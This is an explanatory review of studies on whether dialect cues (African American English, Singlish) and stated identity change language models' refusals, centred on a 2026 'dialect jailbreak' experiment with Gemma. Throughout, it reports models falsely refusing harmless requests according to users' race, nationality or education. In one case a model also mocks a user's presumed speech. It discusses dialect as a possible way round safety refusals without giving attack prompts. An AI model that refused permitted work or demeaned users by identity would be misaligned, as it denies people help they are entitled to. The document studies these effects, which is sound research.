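# Dialect-based jailbreaks: how dialect cues and stated identity change refusals in language models

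## Dialect, stated identity and refusal in language models

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, refuse some requests. Refusals depend mostly on what the user asks for, but cues about who the user is can also affect them. A user can state an identity outright ("I'm Black") or suggest one by writing in a dialect such as African American English (AAE, also called AAVE) or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, reported that refusals rose when a prompt stated that the user was Black and fell to near zero when the prompt only sounded like AAE or Singlish. They called this fall a "dialect jailbreak".

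A harmless question about the Hindu festival Diwali might read "What do people usually do for Diwali?" in Standard American English (SAE), the variety used in US schools and formal writing. With a stated identity, it becomes "I'm Black. What do people usually do for Diwali?" A speaker of African American English (AAE) might write "What people be doing for Diwali?", where "be" expresses the same habitual meaning as "usually".

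All three versions ask for the same thing, so a model with consistent safety behavior would answer them at the same rate. If the dialect-jailbreak claim is right, the version that states "I'm Black" should draw the most refusals and the AAE version almost none. A large gap between those two versions would fit two explanations, and the plain SAE version is needed to tell them apart. If the race label triggers refusals, as Haq and Saldías hypothesize, the model should answer the plain version about as often as the AAE one. If dialect gets a request past the model's defenses, as the word "jailbreak" suggests, the model should refuse the plain version clearly more often than the AAE one.

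### How a model comes to refuse

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which does not teach it to refuse requests reliably. They add refusals afterwards through safety training. *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety project covering ten African languages, trained its model on unsafe prompts paired with refusals and safe prompts paired with safe answers. Many developers add a further round in which human or automated ratings reward the better of several replies. In both steps the model generalizes from examples rather than explicit rules, so it can learn to refuse in response to words that merely tended to appear alongside refusals.

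A safety filter is a classifier, separate from the language model, that reads the user's prompt, the model's reply or both and labels the text safe or unsafe. The service blocks whatever the filter flags. The *AfriGuard* project built both a safety filter, called a guard model, and a refusal model, and gave the guard model an additional training set of English-only prompts about regions of Africa. Two systems with different training can fail on different prompts. Someone using a commercial chatbot usually can't tell whether the filter or the model refused a request. Haq and Saldías ran downloadable models on their own machines to avoid hidden moderation layers, so the refusals they counted came from the models themselves, although their paper uses the term "safety filters".

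Refusals can also be hard or soft. A hard refusal openly declines: "I'm sorry, I can't discuss religious practices." A soft refusal leaves the task undone and deflects or asks for clarification: "Diwali is such a rich subject! Could you share your full question?" Either one is a false refusal if the request was harmless. For example, if a user asks how to stop a clay lamp dripping oil on the windowsill and the model replies that it cannot help with fire, that is a hard false refusal.

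Soft refusals are hard to count because asking for clarification can be evasive or sensible. Haq and Saldías counted such replies as refusals because the user had asked for a one-sentence completion and had not received one. *TukaBench* (2026), a jailbreak benchmark for African languages, has a separate category, "deflection", for off-target or incoherent output. Refusal rates on its harmless prompts were high, often close to half, with no clear difference between English and the African languages. Deflection was more common in the African languages. Counting refusals and deflections together would have obscured this difference, which is evidence that the models had trouble understanding the prompts.

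### AAE and Singlish

Both varieties have their own grammars. ORAAL's *AAL Linguistic Patterns*, a University of Oregon guide to African American Language, states linguists' general position that all language varieties are "systematic and rule governed" and that none is more correct than another.

The "be" in the Diwali question follows a grammatical rule. APiCS Online's *African American English*, a survey chapter on the variety, explains that "Sue be singing" means that Sue usually sings, not necessarily that she is singing now. Because this "be" marks something that recurs, speakers accept "Baptismal pools be behind the choir stands" but reject the same sentence about one particular pool, whose location is not a recurring event. Stressed "been", which linguists write as BIN, marks something that began long ago, so "Sue BIN singing" means that she started long ago and still sings. Several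 negatives can express a single negation, as in "I don't never have no problems", a pattern that AAE shares with many other vernacular dialects.

AAE speakers can also leave out forms of "to be", as in "She tall", but not at random. *AAVE in California* (Rickford, 2015) cites a Los Angeles study whose speakers dropped "are" in 50 of 61 places (82%) but "is" in only 79 of 272 (29%). Speakers almost always keep "I'm" and "it's" whole. Pronunciation follows rules too. "With" can end in an f or a t, but "think" keeps its opening "th", so replacing every "th" with an f would misrepresent the dialect.

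Singlish grew out of contact between English and the other languages of Singapore, and draws words and grammar from Chinese languages, Malay and Tamil. Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, listed ten distinctive features of Singaporean English for their annotators. A question word can stay where the answer would go ("You buy what?"). "Got" can mean that something exists ("Got two pictures on the wall"). Speakers use "Where got?" to challenge what someone has just said. The best-known feature is particles such as "lah", "leh" and "meh", which show the speaker's attitude. They aren't interchangeable, and a single particle can have several functions. According to *Disentangling Singlish Discourse Particles with Task-Driven Representation* (2024), tone would make many of those functions easy to tell apart, but ordinary spelling doesn't record it. A Singlish version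 of the Diwali question might be "Deepavali people usually do what ah?"

Fleisig and colleagues list the missing "to be" and the missing verb ending ("He eat", "He want") as features of both AAE and Singaporean English. A dialect cue, meaning a feature that suggests a speech community without naming it, is therefore often ambiguous.

### Inserted markers and speakers' own writing

Researchers can create a dialect prompt by asking a speaker to write one or by inserting dialect markers into an SAE prompt. Haq and Saldías inserted markers because this gives more control, since everything else in the prompt can stay the same. They acknowledged that their prompts may not capture how native speakers write.

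The best evidence that the choice between speaker-written and rule-generated dialect matters comes from reasoning problems. In *One Language, Many Gaps*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired AAE speakers to rewrite 1,216 problems in coding, logic, math and planning. Average accuracy across the models they tested fell from 59.7% on the standard versions to 52.9% on the rewrites. They then used rules to insert AAE grammar into the standard versions. Scores generally fell further as the features got denser, but even the densest versions lowered scores less than the speakers' rewrites did.

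Part of the difference lay in phrasing that no list of dialect features would include. For example, an AAE writer used "wrap it up" where a standard problem had "encode the answer", and "up" was one of the five tokens that best separated the two sets. These results concern accuracy, and refusals may not behave the same way, but they give reason to doubt that a few markers can represent how a speaker uses a dialect.

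Inserted markers can also be too dense. Fleisig and colleagues took roughly 50 real messages per variety and counted which of their ten features each one contained. The totals were 63 for AAE and 40 for Singaporean English, or about one feature per message. Their lists leave out respellings such as "wif", so these totals are somewhat low. Even so, a test prompt with four or five markers in one sentence probably uses more than most people do.

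Dialects also change over time, which is a further problem when a language model writes the dialect. In *Stylistic Evolution and LLM Neutrality in Singlish Language*, Foo, Li and colleagues (2026) compared Singlish text messages from 2012 to 2021. On their measure, where 1 means that a classifier cannot tell two years apart, similarity fell from 0.94 for neighboring years to 0.75 for years nine apart. Message length distinguished the years better than any other feature, and most particles hardly changed. Foo and colleagues also had six small open models write Singlish. Most produced text that was either convincing but in the style of certain years, or free of any period's style but not much like Singlish.

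### Four cues that are easy to confuse

Another version of the festival question is "I'm Black. What Hindu families be doing for Diwali?" This prompt states the user's identity, names a group, asks about religion, and uses AAE grammar. If a model refuses, the reply alone won't show which of these features caused the refusal. Identifying the cause requires a control condition, a version of the prompt that lacks only the feature under test.

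| Feature under test | Prompt with the feature | Control condition |
|---|---|---|
| User's stated identity | "I'm Black. What do people usually do for Diwali?" | "What do people usually do for Diwali?" |
| Group named in the request | "What do Hindu families usually do for Diwali?" | "What do families usually do for Diwali?" |
| Sensitive topic | "What do people usually do for Diwali?" | "What do people usually do for a school reunion?" |
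| Dialect of the wording | "What people be doing for Diwali?" | "What do people usually do for Diwali?" |

The dialect-jailbreak claim compares stated identity with dialect, but the two carry different information. Using AAE grammar doesn't establish a user's race the way saying "I'm Black" does because, as Fleisig and colleagues point out, some AAE speakers are not African American and some African Americans don't speak AAE.

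Prompts that mention a group are easy to confuse with prompts in which users state their own identity, because both can use the same words. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested neutral sentence templates that mentioned various groups. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the English prompts and none of the Swahili ones, and it refused 17.8% of the English prompts containing "Black person". Google's Gemini refused no prompts in either language. GPT-5.2's refusals suggest that it reacts to particular English words, since it did not refuse the same content in Swahili. They are not evidence of how it treats Black users, because the templates described other people.

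Topic also affects refusals. Among users with a stated identity, Haq and Saldías found more refusals on politics and religion than on gender. An experiment whose dialect prompts were mostly about safe subjects and whose identity prompts were mostly about religion would find a gap in refusals even if neither cue had any effect.

It also matters whose words are in dialect. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) tested how models judged people's traits from tweets in AAE or SAE, so the dialect was in the material to be judged rather than in the user's instruction. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B refused 42% of the AAE prompts and 39% of the SAE prompts. This small gap is the opposite of what a dialect jailbreak would produce. The refusals typically cited rules against profiling or judging individuals. When the model saw an AAE and an SAE tweet side by side, it refused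 only 11% of the time. This drop of around 30 points is much larger than the three-point difference between dialects.

### Two meanings of "jailbreak"

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a harmful request that its safety training should make it refuse. Researchers measure how often jailbreaks succeed with the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer.

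Haq and Saldías tested their "dialect jailbreak" on harmless prompts, which were openings of Wikipedia sentences on sensitive subjects. Models refused these prompts less often when they were written in dialect, but the study left open whether the effect "extends to truly malicious requests". Fewer refusals of harmless prompts means fewer false refusals, which is better service for the user. They also found that the answers to dialect prompts were somewhat more negative in tone. That is a drawback, but a blunter sentence about a politician is much less serious than instructions for hurting someone.

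If dialect made a model less likely to refuse any request, the model would refuse fewer harmless requests and comply with more harmful ones. But a model might also answer every AAE question about Diwali because it correctly classifies them as harmless, and still refuse a dangerous request in the same dialect. A drop in false refusals therefore can't replace a test with harmful requests.

Even for harmful requests, the refusal rate is an unreliable guide to the attack success rate, because a model can fail to refuse without giving the user anything harmful, for example by misreading the request and rambling. *TukaBench* therefore reports harmful answers and deflections together as failures. Harmful prompts in the African languages with the least training data led to more of these failures, while prompts in Swahili, which is better resourced, drew the strongest explicit refusals.

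## Experiments in which the user or the prompt names a group

The dialect-jailbreak claim is based on the assumption that naming an identity makes refusals more likely. Researchers have tested versions of this idea since 2024, but only the experiments in which the user states an identity ("I'm Black") test the claim directly. In others, the prompt tells the model to answer as a Black person would or asks for a sentence about Black people.

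### Users who describe themselves

Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, tested GPT-3.5, which then ran the free version of ChatGPT. They had GPT-3.5 write short biographies in which users introduce themselves, five for each group: conservatives and liberals, men and women, four ethnic groups, three age bands, and fans of every team in the National Football League (NFL). Each biography was followed by a request. There were 45 requests for information that OpenAI's usage policies restrict, 30 for left-wing political positions and 30 for right-wing ones. Li and colleagues kept only requests that GPT-3.5 refused for some users and not others in a trial with 22 biographies. This selection makes differences easier to find, but the refusal rates don't describe ordinary use.

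GPT-3.5 refused political requests much more often when they conflicted with the user's politics. It refused 76% of right-wing requests from liberals and 44% of those from conservatives. It refused 68% of left-wing requests from conservatives and 40% of those from liberals. Li and colleagues call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to give answers that match the user's views. A user's politics had no significant effect on how often the model refused requests for restricted information.

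Ethnicity, gender and age had smaller effects on the political requests. GPT-3.5 refused Asian-American users most often for all three kinds of request. It refused women more often than men when they asked for restricted information or right-wing positions. It refused users aged 55 to 64 least often when they asked for restricted information, and it refused right-wing requests from users aged 13 to 17 more often than those from older users. Refusal rates for Black and White users did not differ significantly for any kind of request (p = 0.052 for restricted information, 0.3 for left-wing positions and 0.4 for right-wing positions), so the study gives little evidence that stating "I'm Black" in particular raises refusals.

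The result for Asian-American users is also less reliable for restricted information than for politics. When Li and colleagues compared two sets of biographies for the same ethnic group, GPT-3.5's refusals differed significantly between the sets for restricted information but not for politics. The biographies contained much more than an ethnic label. For example, the Asian-American and Hispanic ones consistently named the family's country of origin, while the Black and White ones did not always name it.

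When users introduced themselves with a biography of any kind, GPT-3.5 gave fewer hard refusals with stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and more often steered them gently to another subject. It did not refuse less often overall, so a researcher who counted only stock phrases would have wrongly concluded that introducing yourself reduces refusals.

Li and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5 infers a user's politics from other facts in a biography, such as which football team the user supports. For each biography, they measured how often the model refused each request. They correlated these refusal rates with the average rates for declared conservatives and for declared liberals, then subtracted the liberal correlation from the conservative one. A higher score means that the model treated the user more like a conservative. White, male and older users scored higher than Black, female and younger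 ones. Fans of teams with more Republican supporters also tended to score higher, with a moderate correlation of 0.42.

Inferred politics does not explain all the differences in refusals. Los Angeles Chargers fans were refused more often than Philadelphia Eagles fans, by 5 points on requests for restricted information, 7 points on requests for right-wing positions and 10 points on requests for left-wing positions. If a model had only assumed that Chargers fans were liberal or conservative, it should have refused them less often than Eagles fans on requests for one side's positions.

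In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put biographies before ordinary factual questions, where a refusal is nearly always a false refusal. They used 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, which contains science exam questions. They tested the 2024 versions of GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude Opus and Meta's small open model Llama 3-8B.

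Claude refused 10.9% of questions when a biography described the user as less educated and foreign, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. Neither trait had this effect alone. The rate was 3.01% for less educated Americans and 3.77% for highly educated foreigners. GPT-4 and Llama 3 did not refuse less educated foreign users more often than users with no biography. Claude declined to tell one less educated foreign user when ovulation usually occurs, partly because the question had nothing to do with fishing, old cars or folk music, the interests listed in the biography. Some of Claude's replies imitated the way it supposed the user spoke ("I tink da monkey gonna learn").

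These biographies mix stated identity with dialect cues. One user writes, "I come from small village in Russia, not much school there", which states a country and an education level in nonstandard English. Another, from Texas, writes "schoolin'" and "ain't". Claude did not refuse less educated Americans more often, so nonstandard English alone probably wasn't what caused the refusals. But the design can't separate the effect of a foreign user's background from the effect of their English.

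A smaller experiment came closer to doing so. For each country, Poole-Dayan and colleagues wrote paired biographies with similar language and identical hobbies but different education levels. The table gives the percentage of SciQ questions each model answered correctly, counting refusals as incorrect.

| Model | No biography | US, high education | Iran, high education | US, low education | Iran, low education |
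|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| Llama 3-8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |

Claude's accuracy dropped sharply only with the biography of the less educated Iranian. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed. Llama 3 was less accurate with every biography, and less accurate for the highly educated American than for the less educated one, so the extra text itself may have lowered its accuracy.

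English proficiency mattered more consistently than country. On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for non-native speakers. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues adapted biographies of real PhD students from the US, Iran and China, GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed essentially no differences by country. Claude was less accurate for the Iranian students, but on TruthfulQA it was more accurate for the Chinese students than with no biography.

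Recent evidence on stated identity covers many more models, but it concerns nationality. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) gave 24 models requests to help the user gain power, reduce someone else's, or take power from someone. The user's country appeared only in the system prompt, the background text a model reads before the user's message. They then swapped the countries of the user and the affected party between the blocs led by the US and China. Overall refusal rates changed by at most 1.7 percentage points. Refusal rates varied far more between models, from about 1% to 35%.

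A bias can be consistent even when the average gap is small. In requests to take power from someone, the odds of refusal were 16% lower when the US was the victim than when the user was American. Most of this bias came from models protecting American victims less than others, rather than from the user's nationality. The effect disappeared in control requests, which models often refuse but which do not change anyone's power.

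The clearest effect of a stated identity in *PowerBench* came when users said they were AI agents. The odds of refusal roughly doubled for requests about power and rose by 43% for the controls. A user's self-description evidently can affect whether a model refuses, but this result doesn't show that race affects refusals in the same way.

### Models told to answer as someone else

Much of the evidence cited for an identity effect comes from personas, which are roles the prompt assigns to the model. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) opened their prompts with "You are a", followed by one of 162 personas. Seven models then answered knowledge questions, tests of social bias and attitude questionnaires, and rated the toxicity of tweets. As a control, the study used 30 ways of saying "a helpful assistant", which showed how much the results varied with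 wording alone.

Models refused at very different rates when given similar personas. Google's Gemma-7b refused 28.73% of prompts with the persona of a "black person" and 3.00% with that of an "african-american person". On the attitude questionnaires, GPT-4 was five times as likely to refuse as a "black person" than as an "african-american person", and three times as likely as a "homosexual person" than as a "gay person". An experiment that uses only one label for a group may therefore measure the model's reaction to the word more than to the group.

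Five of the seven models refused more often when given the persona "black person" than any other racial persona. The average refusal rate was 9.02% for "black person" and 4.31% for "white person", the next highest. But in some refusals the model objected to playing the role, for example by explaining that an AI cannot be a gay person. A user who says "I'm gay" isn't asking the model to play a role, so that statement shouldn't trigger this kind of refusal.

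In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much personas matter compared with other experimental choices. They tested 15 personas on 16 open models, with nine versions of each prompt. A typical prompt asked how "a Black person" would label a text. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, how polite a text is, or how offensive it is.

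On average, the models refused 1.37% of the logic prompts, 5.64% of the politeness prompts and 14.68% of the offensiveness prompts. Across models and tasks, the Black persona had the highest refusal rate, at 14.67%, and the able-bodied persona had the lowest, at 4.24%. The White persona's rate was nearly as high as the Black persona's, at 12.34%, so mentioning race at all seems to account for much of the effect. Some of these refusals are also defensible, because the prompt asks the model to guess a stranger's opinion from their race.

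Some models refused much more often when they could answer freely. In the offensiveness task, Gemma2-9B refused 39.65% of prompts that let it do so. Its average over all three answer formats was 13.18%, almost exactly a third of that. Because the formats had roughly equal weight, nearly all its refusals must have come from the free format. Instructing it to answer only with the label practically eliminated them. The same calculation gives the same result for Alibaba's Qwen1.5-32B.

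### Requests about a group

In other experiments, the group is the subject of the request. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* combined 50 neutral sentence openings, such as "A [group] is known for...", with terms for groups defined by race, religion, age, disability and five other characteristics. This produced 4,900 English prompts, each with a Swahili translation. GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the English prompts (3.4%) and none of the Swahili translations. Of the refused prompts, 104 concerned race or ethnicity.

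The paper gives refusal rates of 17.8% for "Black person", 11.8% for "Asian person" and 8.9% for "Jewish person". These are probably shares of the 169 refusals, not refusal rates. They match 30, 20 and 15 refusals out of 169, whereas 17.8% of 50 prompts would be 8.9 prompts, which isn't a whole number. If each term appeared once in each of the 50 openings, GPT-5.2 refused 60% of the prompts about a "Black person", 40% for "Asian person" and 30% for "Jewish person". The model's reaction to these words would then be much stronger than the paper suggests, though it would still be a reaction to a person the user mentions rather than to the user.

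Open models can react in the same way. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 of them with several collections of harmless and harmful prompts. In ToxiGen, a collection of statements about social groups, Llama-3.1-8B refused 11.52% of the harmless prompts that referred to Latinos, compared with 8.61% of harmless prompts overall. But ToxiGen's prompts about different groups also differ in content, so the group's name may not be the only reason for the gap.

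The ranking of racial groups is different for image requests. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) found more refusals when requests to transform an image named Asian or Hispanic identities than when they named Black or White ones, and more when they used the word "gay" than when they used "straight". Refusal rates also depended on which set of images the researchers used, and the same request did not always get the same response, so a difference between two groups in a single run is weak evidence.

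### Stated and named religion

Models' answers can change when users state a religion. In *JaleesBench* (2026), which tests AI assistants as spiritual companions for Muslims, general-purpose models cited scripture in 0–4% of first replies to religiously neutral dilemmas. When the prompt said that the user was a practicing Muslim, the figure rose to 64–98%. In an example from *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), parents asked Qwen3-235B to write a message accepting an invitation to lead a beginner coding workshop for families. The model did what each parent asked, but it suggested a "Good Samaritan" story project for a Christian parent and a generic activity for Hindu, Muslim and Jewish parents.

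These are changes in content, and there is much less evidence that a stated religion changes refusals. Al Hasan and Biswas quote one case, in which Llama-3-8B refused a prompt whose writer calls Judaism "my heritage and my identity", with the explanation that its reply might seem discriminatory. This is a false refusal of someone stating their own identity, but one example isn't enough to estimate how often such refusals happen.

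The evidence is better for religions named as the subject of a request. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote 800 templates for requests to demean a group and filled each with 41 group names, ten of them religious. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims and least often when it was Taoists. Refusal rates for Christians and atheists were also repeatedly near the lowest. Because the requests were harmful, a low refusal rate means less protection for the group.

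Khorramrouz and Levy also replaced "Jews" with "Jewish people" and found no significant difference. This contrasts with the large effect of synonyms on personas. The harmful content of the request may make the exact label matter less. Changing Gemini's adjustable safety filter from off to blocking high-risk content also didn't significantly alter the model's mix of answers and refusals, so that filter probably didn't cause the differences between groups.

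Models also tend to refuse harmless requests more often when the requests name Jews or Muslims. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of the harmless ToxiGen prompts that referred to Jews, its highest rate for any group. In the persona experiment by Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, the refusal rate was 8.33% for the Muslim persona, 5.62% for the Christian one and 4.49% for the atheist one.

### What replicates across models

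The ranking of religions is the most consistent pattern. It appears in experiments with harmful requests and with personas, and in models from several companies, though mostly where the prompt names a religion without saying that the user belongs to it. Rankings by race are less stable. GPT-3.5 refused Asian-American users most, Black personas tend to rank first in persona experiments, and Asian and Hispanic identities rank above both Black and White ones in image requests.

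The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues estimated that the choice of model influenced refusals most, followed by the task, the persona and the wording. Newer models often refused less. On the offensiveness task, Llama2-13B refused 87.36% of persona prompts and Llama3.2-3B only 0.10%. Qwen's refusal rate fell from 17.27% to zero between two generations of its 32-billion-parameter model. Gemma's rose from 0.19% for Gemma-7B to 13.18% for Gemma2-9B, which almost never refused the same task without a persona.

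Al Hasan and Biswas argue that refusal behavior is stable within a model family, but their figures for Llama fit this poorly. On the harmless ToxiGen prompts, Llama-2-7B refused 6.62%, Llama-3-8B 17.08% and Llama-3.1-8B 8.61%. The differences between families in these refusals were also not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The behavior of one Llama or Gemma model is therefore a poor basis for predicting that of the next.

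Refusals can also be rare when nobody states an identity. Al Hasan and Biswas tested the models on BOLD, a collection of Wikipedia sentence openings that Haq and Saldías also used for their prompts. Llama-2-7B refused 8.87% of the openings and Gemma-2-9B refused 2.34%, while several Qwen and DeepSeek models refused almost none. Haq and Saldías concentrated on sensitive subjects, where refusals may be more common, but many models normally refuse almost none of these sentences, so dialect isn't needed to explain a rate near zero.

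The simplest version of the claim, that a short statement of race changes whether a model refuses a request, remains largely untested. Li and colleagues embedded race in whole biographies and tested one model, and neither Poole-Dayan and colleagues nor Martorell and colleagues varied race. Haq and Saldías added a short statement of race to harmless prompts and found significant differences between stated races in only one model, Gemma-3-12B.

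## The experiment that compared stated race with dialect

In a study presented at FAccT 2026, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, Haq and Saldías tested whether models respond to a user's identity or to the way the user signals it. Earlier experiments, including the one by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, often mixed the two. Haq and Saldías put stated race and dialect in separate prompts and kept the request the same.

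### The sentences to complete

Each request gave the model the opening of a Wikipedia sentence to finish. The openings came from *BOLD* (Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues, 2021), a set of 23,679 taken from English articles to measure bias in generated text. Each has six to nine words and includes the name of a person, profession, belief or ideology. Two examples are "As a religion, Islam emphasizes the" and "Over the years, Isaac Hayes was able".

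Haq and Saldías used four topics: gender, race, religion and politics. The gender openings are about individual actors and actresses, and the race openings are about named Americans from four ethnic groups, so most of them don't discuss gender or race. The religion and politics openings are about beliefs and ideologies, including fascism and anarchism. Religion was a topic in this experiment, but no user stated a religion.

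Haq and Saldías aimed for 600 openings per topic, divided equally among each topic's groups. When a group had too few, they took all of them. They had little to choose from for religion, since BOLD has only 639 openings for seven belief systems. After cleaning, 2,219 openings remained, and the refusal results cover 2,201 of them in each condition.

### The two models

Gemma-3-12B is a 12-billion-parameter model from Google. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), its safety training targets child abuse, harmful disclosure of personal data, hate speech and harassment, dangerous content, sexually explicit content and unsound medical advice. Finishing an encyclopedia sentence doesn't normally fall under any of these, so nearly every refusal in the experiment was a false refusal. To reduce made-up facts, Google also trained Gemma on examples that encouraged refusals,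 so the model may have learned to decline some requests for reasons unrelated to harm.

The other model was Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B. The Qwen team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of models that read text, images and video, built on the company's Qwen3 language models. Haq and Saldías gave Qwen3-VL-8B only text. It did not refuse any prompts, so all the refusal results come from Gemma.

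### Six versions of each prompt

In three versions, which the paper calls "explicit", a short biography described the user as a White, Black or Singaporean man. Only that word changed. The man apparently worked in sales, since one of Gemma's replies ended "Good luck with your sales work." The paper treats "Singaporean" as a racial category, although it is a nationality.

The biography went into the system prompt. Gemma 3's documented chat format has markers for user and model turns but none for a system prompt, so the biography probably reached Gemma as part of the user's message.

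The other three versions, which the paper calls "implicit", signalled identity only through the wording of the instruction. Haq and Saldías wrote the instruction, which asked for a completion of one sentence, in AAE, Singlish or SAE, and left the opening unchanged. A model in the AAE condition therefore read a short AAE instruction followed by a fragment of ordinary Wikipedia prose.

The AAE instruction used "I'ma" for "I'm going to", "wif" for "with" and "lil'" for "little". The Singlish instruction ended its first clause with "lah", left out the subject "I" and used "one", which has several functions in Singlish, including emphasis. Both kept the keywords and intent of the SAE instruction.

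The SAE instruction without a stated identity was the control condition. The paper also calls it "White implicit", and its regressions group it with AAE and Singlish under the label "implicit dialect". The paper's results for "implicit dialect" are therefore often averages over three conditions, one of which contains no dialect.

### How the study counted refusals

A program counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of 13 phrases. Haq and Saldías compiled the list after examining 250 sample prompts. It includes standard refusals such as "I cannot" and "violates my policy", but also "please provide" and "provide the full prompt", which are typical of requests for clarification. Soft refusals of this kind made up 1,705 of the 1,743 refusals the program found.

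Two reviewers then checked a sample of 504 replies, 42 from each of the 12 available combinations of model, topic and keyword result. There were only 12 because Qwen had no refusals. The program had counted 168 of the sampled replies as refusals, and both reviewers agreed with all of them. Among the other 336, one reviewer found three refusals that the program had missed and the other found two. Precision, the share of counted refusals that were real, was therefore 1.000. Recall, the share of real refusals that the program counted, averaged 0.985.

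The recall figure is probably too high for the full set of replies. Refusals made up a third of the sample but only 13.2% of Gemma's replies, so the sample underrepresented the replies that could contain a missed refusal. If the two or three missed refusals were all Gemma's, they came from a sample of 168 replies. The same rate across all 11,463 Gemma replies not counted as refusals would mean about 140 to 200 missed refusals and a recall of about 0.9. That is still good for a list of phrases, and the missed refusals would affect the comparison mainly if they were concentrated in certain conditions.

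### Similarity to Wikipedia

For replies that were not refusals, Haq and Saldías measured how close the completion was to the original Wikipedia sentence. They used *BERTScore*, a method that Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) developed for judging translations and image captions. It compares meanings instead of exact words, so "consumers prefer imported cars" can match "people like foreign cars".

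A language model first converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context. The method then finds the most similar token in the other text, for every token in both texts, and averages the similarities:

- Recall is the average best match for the tokens in the Wikipedia sentence.
- Precision is the average best match for the tokens in the reply.
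- The final score, F1, is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If an opening had several Wikipedia references, Haq and Saldías kept the highest score.

Raw scores fall in a narrow range, so differences on this scale look smaller than they are. Zhang and colleagues suggest converting each score to (score − *b*) / (1 − *b*), where *b* is the average score of randomly paired sentences. If *b* were 0.8, a raw difference of 0.01 would become 0.05. The scores in this experiment averaged about 0.88, so they appear to be raw.

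Haq and Saldías present the score as a measure of hallucination and quality, but a reply can resemble the reference and still be wrong. The models' replies give different years for when the former congressman Jesse Jackson Jr. left the House (2010, 2011 and 2013), yet sentences that differ only in the year would get almost the same score.

### Negative regard

The third measure concerns tone. *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2019) introduced "regard", which is how favorably a text presents a group of people. Regard can differ from the text's general mood. In one of the paper's examples, a person "known for his kindness, had died alone", which is sad but presents him favorably.

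Haq and Saldías used a classifier trained on that study's data, which gives the probability that a text shows negative regard. They subtracted the probability for the Wikipedia sentence from the probability for the reply. If the reply scored 0.30 and the Wikipedia sentence 0.40, the gap would be −0.10, so the model's version was less negative. The subtraction keeps a model from being scored as hostile just because the original sentence was about a crime or a war.

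This is the weakest of the three measures. Sheng and colleagues trained their original classifier on 212 labelled sentences about gender, race and sexual orientation, and it was right slightly less than 80% of the time. Dhamala and colleagues used it only for the gender openings and two of the racial groups, because it had been trained on so few groups. Haq and Saldías also applied the measure to religion and politics, where many sentences describe a doctrine rather than a person.

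### How often Gemma refused

| Stated identity | Language of the instruction | Refusals out of 2,201 | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | SAE | 637 | 28.9% |
| White | SAE | 455 | 20.7% |
| Singaporean | SAE | 414 | 18.8% |
| None | AAE | 119 | 5.4% |
| None | SAE (control) | 100 | 4.5% |
| None | Singlish | 18 | 0.8% |

Gemma refused users identified as Black 8.3 percentage points more often than users identified as White. It refused much more often when a biography stated any identity than when none was stated. Even the lowest of the three refusal rates with a biography was more than three times the rate for African American English (AAE). Gemma refused AAE prompts slightly more often than the plain control prompts in Standard American English, and only Singlish brought refusals close to zero.

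Gemma refused 706 openings, including "Collectivist anarchism could also be seen as", in some conditions and complied with them in others. Haq and Saldías found a highly significant difference in refusal rates between stated Black and stated White users within this subset (Z = 11.32). They argue that this rules out the content of the openings as the cause of the difference.

The subset adds little to the main table because every opening already appeared in all six conditions. Openings that Gemma always refused or always completed don't affect the difference in refusal counts between two conditions. Removing them leaves the same gap of 182 refusals over about a third as many openings, which increases both the percentage gap and the test statistic.

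### The regression for refusals

Haq and Saldías also fitted a logistic mixed-effects regression, which estimates the effects of race, topic and type of cue together. If *p* is the probability that Gemma refuses a prompt, the model is:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = baseline + race + topic + implicit + (race × topic) + (race × implicit) + (topic × implicit) + opening

The quantity *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds of refusal. A refusal rate of 20% means odds of 0.25, or one refusal for every four completions. The baseline is a stated White user with an opening about gender. "Implicit" marks the versions without a stated identity. The products are interactions, which let one effect depend on another. For example, dropping the biography can affect refusal more when the opening is about politics than when it is about gender. "Opening" is a random intercept, which adjusts for each sentence opening separately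 because Gemma refuses some openings more often than others, regardless of who asks.

The results are odds ratios. A ratio of 2 doubles the odds of refusal and a ratio of 0.5 halves them. These are the main ones:

| Term | What it measures | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Stated Black compared with stated White, on gender | 8.01 (3.98–16.11) |
| Singaporean | Stated Singaporean compared with stated White, on gender | 1.12 (0.54–2.32) |
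| Politics | Politics compared with gender, for stated White users | 11.33 (3.96–32.45) |
| Religion | Religion compared with gender, for stated White users | 4.68 (1.53–14.33) |
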